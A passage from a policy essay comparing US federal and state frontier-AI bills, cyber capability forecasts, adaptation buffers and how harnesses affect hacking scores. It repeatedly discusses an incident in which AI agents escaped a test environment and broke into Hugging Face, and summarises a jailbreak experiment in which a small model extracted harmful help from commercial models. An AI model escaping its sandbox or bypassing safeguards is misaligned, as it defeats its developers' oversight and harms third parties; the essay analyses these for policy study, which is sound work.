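The break-in quickly became an argument for legislation. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, their colleague Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

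Three state legislatures had acted earlier. California enacted SB 53 in 2025 and reserved its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois' legislature passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, independent audits are the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt at a federal law, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, also set its threshold at $500 million. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, the draft's provisions seemed to come from the three state laws.

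Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules, has also written a draft federal bill but has not published the text. The coverage tests below come from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company says the draft puts into legal form.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety plans and model reports, report serious incidents |
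| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports for all; safety plans and yearly audits for large developers; continuous outside assessment for very large ones |
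| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operators that sell systems costing over $100 million in computing to develop, and earn at least $500 million from them | Keep the ability to shut systems down, report incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, undergo outside evaluation |

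Nearly all of these are hybrids in which a feature of the model, usually training compute, helps determine which companies are covered, but the duties extend to a company's wider conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this combination as a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back some of the difficulties of measuring compute.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act have much in common, including their reliance on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would then let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model by order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called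 the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

At the start of December 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended on 3 January. H.R. 9925 had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. New York's state law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

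The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is its effect on those state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the Act's targets. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. Trahan's rewrite would displace only weaker state rules.

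### Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the Hugging Face incident

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The bill was introduced two days after the disclosure, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it may not cover the break-in, and the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) support this.

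A "covered technology" is one whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A leading OpenAI model of 2026 very probably qualifies.

To be a "covered entity", a company must operate a covered technology, make "such technology" available to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. "Such technology" could mean the company's covered technology in general or only the particular system that misbehaved. Under the first reading, OpenAI meets the last two conditions, because it sells other large models and easily earns that much in total. Under the second, the research model fails both, because outsiders couldn't use it and it had no sales. Even a commercial model launched in 2026 would fail the revenue condition for that year, because it earned nothing in 2025.

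The bill's definition of a covered incident is a bigger problem. It counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke in during a structured test. Otherwise, the break-in would seem to qualify as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill sets no minimum amount of damage for such scenarios.

There is a reasonable argument that the exclusion doesn't cover agents that escape a test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment no longer controls agents that have left it. A court might accept this, or it might reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments. The department couldn't settle the matter by regulation. The bill lets it update the definitions of covered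 entity and covered technology every year, so it could address unreleased models, but gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident. Congress would have to amend the text, for instance to exclude only events that stay within the test environment.

A shutdown power may not have helped much, because OpenAI's staff considered stopping the evaluation on 27 June and chose not to.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the case better. It covers internal use, and its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for tests. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to believe an incident had occurred. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that the signals of May and June didn't qualify. The provisions on outside assessment might have mattered more. The largest developers,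 presumably including OpenAI, would have to give a licensed assessor access to records, staff and systems, and the assessor would report at least every six months. If a company restricted the inquiry, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood, the assessor would have to report the restriction.

### A capable developer with $100 million in revenue

Any rule based on company size will miss small companies, some of which may build dangerous models. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year, all from AI, and spends $400 million a year on AI development. After three years at this rate, it has trained a model that is very good at hacking, using more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing.

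| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heaviest duties | $100 million is below $500 million | Not covered |
| H.R. 9925, large developer | Over 36 months, revenue of $300 million exceeds $50 million, and spending of $1.2 billion exceeds $1 billion | Covered |
| H.R. 9925, very large developer | Revenue is below $5 billion and spending below $10 billion | Not covered |
| H.R. 9917 | $100 million is below $500 million | Not covered |
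| Anthropic's criteria | Revenue is below $500 million, and yearly spending below $1 billion | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Yearly spending is below $1 billion | Not covered |

Only the FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers this developer, partly because it counts total spending over three years. The company would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit, but it would not face the continuous outside assessment.

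Suppose a laboratory has no product and no revenue but spends $2 billion a year. Anthropic's criteria and the Carnegie wording both cover it, because high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires revenue as well as spending, so the laboratory would have only the basic duties that apply to every developer above 10²⁶ operations. This is odd because revenue shows how many customers a company has, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were driven by a model with no customers. Spending is the better test for cyber risk, though an efficient developer could still stay below a spending threshold.

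Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to many small developers. They argue that large companies would still need supervision even then, because new dangers would probably appear there first, and that society would have to spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to regulate the largest companies, but it doesn't show that regulating them is enough. Their reply to deliberate evasion is better. If a large developer split itself into smaller firms, courts could treat them as one, as they already do in banking and labour law. The federal bills also count affiliates together.

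Lowering the thresholds would catch more of the small developers, but it would also increase the cost to companies that pose little danger. A company can spend a great deal on AI without building anything useful to a hacker. The usual protections for such companies are a high threshold, a second condition based on the model, and duties that grow with size. The FRONTIER Act has all of these, and it requires officials to review the figures at least every two years. But it allows them only to raise the thresholds, so they could release harmless companies from the rules but not bring in a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

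### Whether paperwork would replace testing

A company can publish an excellent safety plan and still run a dangerous experiment. Officials who mainly collect plans, summaries and audit reports may learn a lot about a developer's procedures but little about what its models can do.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is open to this criticism. The auditor determines whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own safety plan, and a developer can fully comply with a weak plan. Minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department would limit the problem, depending on how strict they were. Assessors of very large developers have the more useful task of judging whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. The objection is fairly strong for developers in the middle tier, including the one with $100 million in revenue.

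Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a law aimed at companies can also require tests, and can require the results at better times. Under a rule about models, a developer discloses its findings when it releases a "new" model, which leaves room for dispute over whether an altered model is new. Under a rule about companies, it could have to disclose at fixed intervals any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large jump in ability, whatever the company called it. If OpenAI had been under such a duty in 2026, it might have had to tell officials about the research model before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

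## The case for tracking capability across the field

Under a duty to report, officials would learn about one company's model. That would help them much less once a second company had built something as strong, or a third had published the parameters of its own model. People who favour sector-wide oversight expect this to happen, because they think that when one developer's model can hack at a certain level, other developers' models soon will too. If so, holding back one model protects people only for a while. Officials mostly need to know when an ability will be common and whether defenders will be ready.

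*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents an early academic version of the case. It argues that controls on which systems companies build and how those systems spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper therefore urges governments to work on adaptation too, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has spread to a given extent.

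### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner made the best-known version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready to stop them, but she doubts that any government can indefinitely prevent the ability from spreading.

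Her reason is that training the world's best model costs more every year, while matching a given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the best models (a "frontier target") can focus on a few enormous computing centres, but one aimed at a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid (a "fixed-capability target"), has to cover a growing number of people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

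She proposes that governments use the interval before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It starts when defenders can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and ends when the ability is widely available. If those dates are t₁ and t₂, the buffer is

B = t₂ − t₁.

Suppose a developer's model gains an ability in January and freely available models match it in November. Officials have ten months to prepare if they learn of the ability in January, but only five if they learn of it when the model goes on sale in June.

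A government can lengthen the buffer by moving either date. Keeping the strongest models private for a while delays t₂ if other developers don't reach the same level on their own. Better forecasts and tests make t₁ earlier. Toner supports both, so her view allows for testing before release as a way to gain preparation time.

She suggests that governments use the buffer to teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, get new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she isn't a cybersecurity expert and offers these ideas as a sketch. She also admits the buffer may be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

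### Resilience, and waiting before regulating

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the costs of restriction. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, as a main defence against misuse. They return to resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that a government could keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer only by restricting open-weight models and paid access to strong ones, and that it might end up licensing what companies and researchers can publish. They do not object to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders more time.

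Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated flaw-finding. Fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who had better access to the software they were testing. This precedent is less encouraging about the rest of an attack. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, people still have to write the exploit and move through the network, whereas the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range carried out the whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition and think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

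In May 2026, while the White House was considering a formal review of new models, Uren recommended "watching and learning" before setting any strict rules (*Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, 2026). He cited an experiment by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who used older commercial and open-weight models in his own harness to rediscover flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Uren concluded that limiting the newest models to an approved group for 90 days would achieve less than officials hoped. Provos is an expert, though, so his result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the same models, and restricting the newest ones may still limit novices.

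Uren also listed what a government should measure while it waits:

- how many previously unknown flaws each new model brings to light, how severe they are, and whether the number is rising
- whether software makers are repairing them
- what people can find with older and open-weight models
- whether the leading developers are behaving responsibly

Only the last item concerns particular companies.

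### Whether every ability spreads

The premise that other developers catch up is true on some measures of ability and false on others. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on training rises exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both. After *t* years the leader's effective computing power is bᵗC₀ and the other developer's is aᵗC₀, where C₀ is the starting level and b > a > 1. The researchers call a performance measure P "meek" if the gap between the two eventually closes for any such growth rates:

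P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

Any measure with a ceiling, such as a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, passes this test because both models approach the same ceiling. A measure without a ceiling passes only if it grows more slowly than log log C. A time horizon has no ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues class it among the measures on which the gap persists.

Some invented numbers show how far the measures can diverge. Let both models start with a 50% failure rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks and a time horizon of 10 minutes. Each time effective computing power grows a hundredfold, the failure rate falls to a tenth and the horizon becomes ten times as long. The leader's computing power grows tenfold a year and the other developer's threefold. After four years:

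| | Success on the fixed tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 99.5% | 16.7 hours |
| Fixed-budget model | 94.4% | 1.5 hours |

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital with outdated software has a fixed task, for which a cheaper model is nearly as good as the leading one. The leading model keeps its advantage when a spy agency is trying to stay ahead of a target that defends itself with the newest model. The argument for preparing is therefore strongest for poorly defended organisations, whose attackers don't need the best model available.

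The theory describes the long run and can't show whether catching up takes six months or six years. The AI Security Institute has found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed the leading models in hacking by six to ten months, and that the gap has recently been smaller.

### From task times to a doubling time

AISI estimates the speed of progress from its 80% cyber time horizons, using the curve H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking logarithms gives

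log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

This is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time *d* in months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Doubling every 8 months means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and doubling every 4.7 months means a factor of about 5.9.

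The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning defences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours, a full working day for an expert, would take a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months if each doubling took 8 months, but only 23 months if each took 4.7. A government that had planned around the first estimate would have lost 16 months of expected preparation time when AISI published the second.

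Two other organisations have produced comparable figures. METR measures horizons for software engineering, a broader skill, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested AI hacking with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the hacking horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

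| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| The same, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 7.6 to 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

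The recent figures are close enough to support planning for a doubling every four to six months. They aren't fully independent, since Lyptus borrowed METR's method, and any flaw in comparing models with human task times would affect them all. The horizons also depend on the chosen success rate. Lyptus estimates horizons of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate, which can't be compared directly with Sonnet's 16 minutes because that figure uses a different rate.

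### When the models outgrew the tests

Two models then did much better than AISI's curve had implied. AISI's hacking tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its token cap. To find a model's 80% horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough that the model starts to fail. It had none left, so it could plot the two models only with very wide upper error bars.

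The token cap exists partly because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But newer models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the cap probably hides some of the recent progress.

AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Capability could also rise substantially without a new release. AISI received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, which completed the industrial range Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed it.

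AISI doesn't appear to have published a new doubling time since. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI described progress since April 2026 as "striking" after two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, and found no evidence that the acceleration would slow. That warning is useful, but planners can't calculate a date from it. To estimate a doubling time again, AISI needs harder tasks with known human completion times. Experts have to spend days on each of these tasks, so a measured trend is least precise when models improve fastest.

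### Warnings and patching deadlines

AISI shares its findings with the NCSC, which turns them into advice for businesses. In spring 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a coming "vulnerability patch wave" as AI exposed flaws that had accumulated in software for decades. Uren expects several waves, one for each new generation of models. Mozilla alone reported fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after getting access to Mythos Preview.

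Faster growth in AI hacking capabilities can also lead to shorter deadlines for installing security fixes. American government departments normally had three weeks to install the fix for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, but in May 2026 CISA was considering cutting this to as little as three days. Uren approves, but thinks organisations would gain more from basic measures that limit the damage from any flaw, including undiscovered ones.

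On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious hacking would soon be broadly available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes a related warning that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months. An organisation that reviews its defences every three years would be relying on assumptions that were several generations of models out of date.

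The spy agencies' advice was mostly familiar. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks*, Toby Murray says defenders can no longer wait weeks to install patches, and that buying AI tools before getting the basics right would be a mistake.

The NCSC became more specific after the Zero Energy results. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh told British organisations to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his main recommendations. He advised organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet and to know who is responsible for those that remain online. He also wanted them to deal with flaws in hours instead of days, take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and be able to isolate and restore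 a compromised system while keeping essential services running. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new and said only the urgency had changed.

This is the trend's most direct practical use, and it doesn't depend on which company built the model. But a rural hospital with no security team can't repair flaws within hours, even if an agency tells it to. Such organisations need tools, money or people along with the warning.

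### The defensive half of the June order

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 is meant to supply some of these. A large part of the order concerns defence, though its provisions on testing have had most of the attention. The table is based on summaries by two law firms, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026).

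| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems, and help others get defensive tools | 30 days |
| The defence secretary and the Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and national security systems | 30 days |
| The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days |
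| The Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |

The order also tells the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could pay for finding flaws with AI.

If AI companies, banks and agencies all scan the same software, they will report many of the same flaws and many false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check which flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute the repairs. But companies take part voluntarily and, as Cooley points out, the order creates no new civil liability, so a software maker that ignored a serious flaw would face no new penalty under it.

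CISA must also make defensive tools easier to get for state and local governments and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools can include the covered frontier models that the NSA designates. The order's defensive provisions therefore depend on its testing provisions, because officials need to know which models are unusually capable before they can decide which defenders should get them first.

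Restricting access to a model can keep it from defenders. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before others got access. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Uren cites, the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 companies. Each of those companies might have misused the model or leaked access to it, but each could also have used the time to fix its own systems.

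### OpenAI's blueprint for defenders

OpenAI makes a similar argument as a developer in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Toner's adaptation buffer is a similar idea, but Toner stresses the warning time rather than a temporary advantage for defenders.

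The blueprint proposes that governments require four groups to secure the systems they control: the developers of advanced models, the services that run them, the organisations that offer them to customers, and the users. It also calls for public money to modernise defences, and for work on old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI connects the proposals to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and lists AI systems that go beyond their intended boundaries as a risk alongside malicious users.

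OpenAI has an interest in dividing responsibility this way, because it spreads duties across many organisations and because the company sells the tools that defenders would use. The proposals may still be right, but governments should check OpenAI's account of the benefits against other evidence.

OpenAI has begun to provide access itself. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. Its Daybreak for America programme offers models to local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products. This may matter more to a small hospital than direct access would, since the hospital probably relies on such services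 already.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports early results from Europe. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and its partner CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws the review found and confirmed 95% as real.

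These are real benefits, and MikroTik's users got protection from attacks that were already happening. But OpenAI selected the examples, and the defenders were expert agencies. Researchers directed the Polish work and tested each finding on real systems. The 95% figure covers only the findings that maintainers assessed, so it isn't an accuracy rate for the models. It is unclear how much a water company with two IT staff would gain from the same access.

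### Planning for a date nobody can predict

Critics of sector-wide oversight can point to AISI's record. Its November estimate was out of date by February, the next models exceeded the February estimate, and AISI did not foresee that any model would solve Zero Energy in 2026. AISI itself says its results don't show when AI will reach a particular level of ability.

Progress could also speed up further. According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister at the end of November, warning that developers' growing use of AI to build new AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They called this a conjecture and said that shortages of computing power or data might slow progress down.

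Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that preparation doesn't require forecasting the first jump. Under Toner's definition, a sudden advance by one developer can itself serve as the warning. Officials then need to estimate how long the ability will take to spread, using the measured lag between leading and freely available models. Most of the NCSC's recommendations are also worth following whatever the date.

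The reply works only if some time passes between the first demonstration and wide access. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview provided that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. Anyone who could get past the safeguards had the capability at once, so defenders had no time to prepare. Tracking the trend can't replace decisions about individual releases in such cases, because those decisions determine how much time defenders get.

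Toner excludes from her argument the risk that AI systems themselves get out of control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were using a model that no outsider had, so its abilities did harm without spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that resilience helps wherever an attack comes from, and better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage. But nobody there could have prepared for that model's specific abilities, because only OpenAI knew about them.

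### Who acts on the warning

Unlike a test of one model, a rising trend doesn't identify anyone who has to respond. Thousands of organisations may each decide that the warning is mainly for others, and an agency that only gives advice can't make them act.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider resilience safer than restricting AI companies, though they acknowledge that it is harder to achieve. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many bodies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all three. Restrictions look attractive by comparison because the president can often impose them alone and the burden falls on the businesses that created the risk. But a single discovery that made strong models cheap to train could defeat a policy that relies on restricting a few companies.

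Estonia provides an example of planning that gives people specific jobs. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes senior Estonian officials, assumes that attacks will get cheaper and more frequent and that some will succeed. It proposes that the state decide in advance which services must never fail, the "Minimum Viable State", and protect the systems that people rely on to establish trust. It also proposes enforceable security standards, automated defence within the law, a plan for mobilising the whole country, and prompt honesty with the public after an attack. These measures are meant to keep any single incident from being decisive.

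The doctrine partly answers the complaint about responsibility, because enforceable standards give particular organisations duties, even though a general trend prompted the standards. But Estonia is small and has lived with this threat since a large cyberattack in 2007, so its example provides little evidence about whether a bigger and more divided government could do the same.

### Data that developers control

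Tracking the whole field also depends on the leading companies. Levi and colleagues note that AISI's testing before release is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it. According to Inc. Russia, the letter to the prime minister adds that developers may never release some of the strong models they use internally. Governments could therefore learn about new abilities late and lose the first part of the adaptation buffer.

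Some evidence is available without the developers' help. Anyone can test an open-weight model. Officials can also count reported flaws, track how quickly software makers repair them and examine real attacks, as Uren suggested. These measures are good for checking whether defences are keeping up, but they give defenders little advance warning because they mostly reveal an ability after people have started using it.

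An early warning therefore requires access to the strongest models before release, which advocates of testing individual models also want. If one company refused, the trend data would have a gap, and if that company were in the lead, officials could underestimate the whole field's capability. AISI plans to publish draft industry standards on monitoring advanced models and on openness about automated research, but they would be voluntary, so a developer could still withhold its strongest model.

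## Whether a test of one model measures the danger

Even if every developer submitted its strongest model for testing, the scores would still depend on the harness and the token budget. Firm-specific rules, such as the EU's compute threshold and the review proposed in the American AI Security Act, mostly treat hacking ability as a property of the model. Critics think it is a property of the model, harness, budget and test together. If they are right, a government could restrict one model and leave much of the danger in place, because somebody could build a better harness around a model that is already public.

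### A tiny model in an elaborate pipeline

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) supports the critics with an experiment on a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws of different types in it, along with safe code that a simple scanner would flag.

In the full pipeline, several copies of the model examined the source code in different roles, while software searched for suspicious patterns. The pipeline also ran the program on test inputs, starting from examples the researchers had written by hand, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. For comparison, the researchers switched off the pattern search, their own test inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the model got credit only if it wrote an input that crashed the program or cited the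 right line of code.

| Set-up | Flaws found, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 |
| Without the hand-built parts, counting correctly cited lines | 2 |
| Without the hand-built parts, counting crashes | 0 |

Even in the full pipeline, conventional tools found nearly all the flaws. Another part of the pipeline also found the one flaw that the researchers credited to the model. Treating 9 out of 9 as the model's own score would therefore greatly overstate its contribution.

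The researchers put no weight on their pipeline's perfect score, because there was only one target and they had revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. An early version had read the answers from comments in the source code. The researchers base their argument on the gap between the two set-ups, which is fair, but the hand-built parts contained a good deal of knowledge about this program, and the gap would probably be smaller on unfamiliar software. They also tested only one size of model, so they can't say whether a larger one would have found the flaws unaided, and they don't claim that harnesses matter more than models.

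A second experiment tested jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Copies of the same small model made 225 attempts to get forbidden help from each of two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each commercial model then judged the other's answers. By that measure, 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude succeeded. One of the researchers then read the answers judged successful and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o and in none on Claude. GPT-4o had often marked Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance.

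One person's reading is weak evidence for exact percentages, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o as much more harmful than the other model. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed this difference in harm.

### How far a harness can move a score

Riegler and colleagues cite a much larger project as evidence that harnesses matter for strong models too. Hanzhi Liu, Chaofan Shou and colleagues built AgentFlow, a program that redesigns harnesses automatically. It tries a harness, reads the output of the software under test, identifies which part failed and rewrites it. They write in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that changing only the harness can change a model's success rate several-fold. The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026) quotes the paper's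 range as 20% to 80% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that a model performs by typing commands. These tasks test general computing skills rather than hacking.

The fourfold range probably exaggerates how much an attacker gains by choosing one good harness over another. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists eleven harnesses running the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. They score between 60.9% and 84.3%, so the best scores about 1.4 times as high as the worst. AgentFlow, which started from 35.2%, has the top score. But it chose among harnesses by their scores on the benchmark's tasks, so some of that gain may not carry over to other work.

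AgentFlow's results on Google's Chrome browser are harder to discount. With Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, and Google confirmed them all. The search took a week on 192 advanced chips, or about 32,000 chip-hours, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford.

In other comparisons on general computing tasks, the harness's effect on scores varied widely. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), collected results for 20 models, each run in at least three harnesses on the same benchmark. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 43.1 in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports an 18-point gap for one model, and the best harness varied from model to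 model.

Other results show smaller gaps between harnesses. In Terminal-Bench's own table, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in one harness and 78.2% in another, and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% and 80.4%, with margins of error of about two points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that one widely cited comparison relies mostly on single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference it found between harnesses.

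A harness can also change how many tokens a model uses to solve a task without changing its score much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three harnesses and finds pass rates within 8 points of each other for the same model, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. This matters for hacking because an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the harness that uses fewer tokens. A test that caps tokens may also favour one harness over another for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

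### Whether the model sets the ceiling

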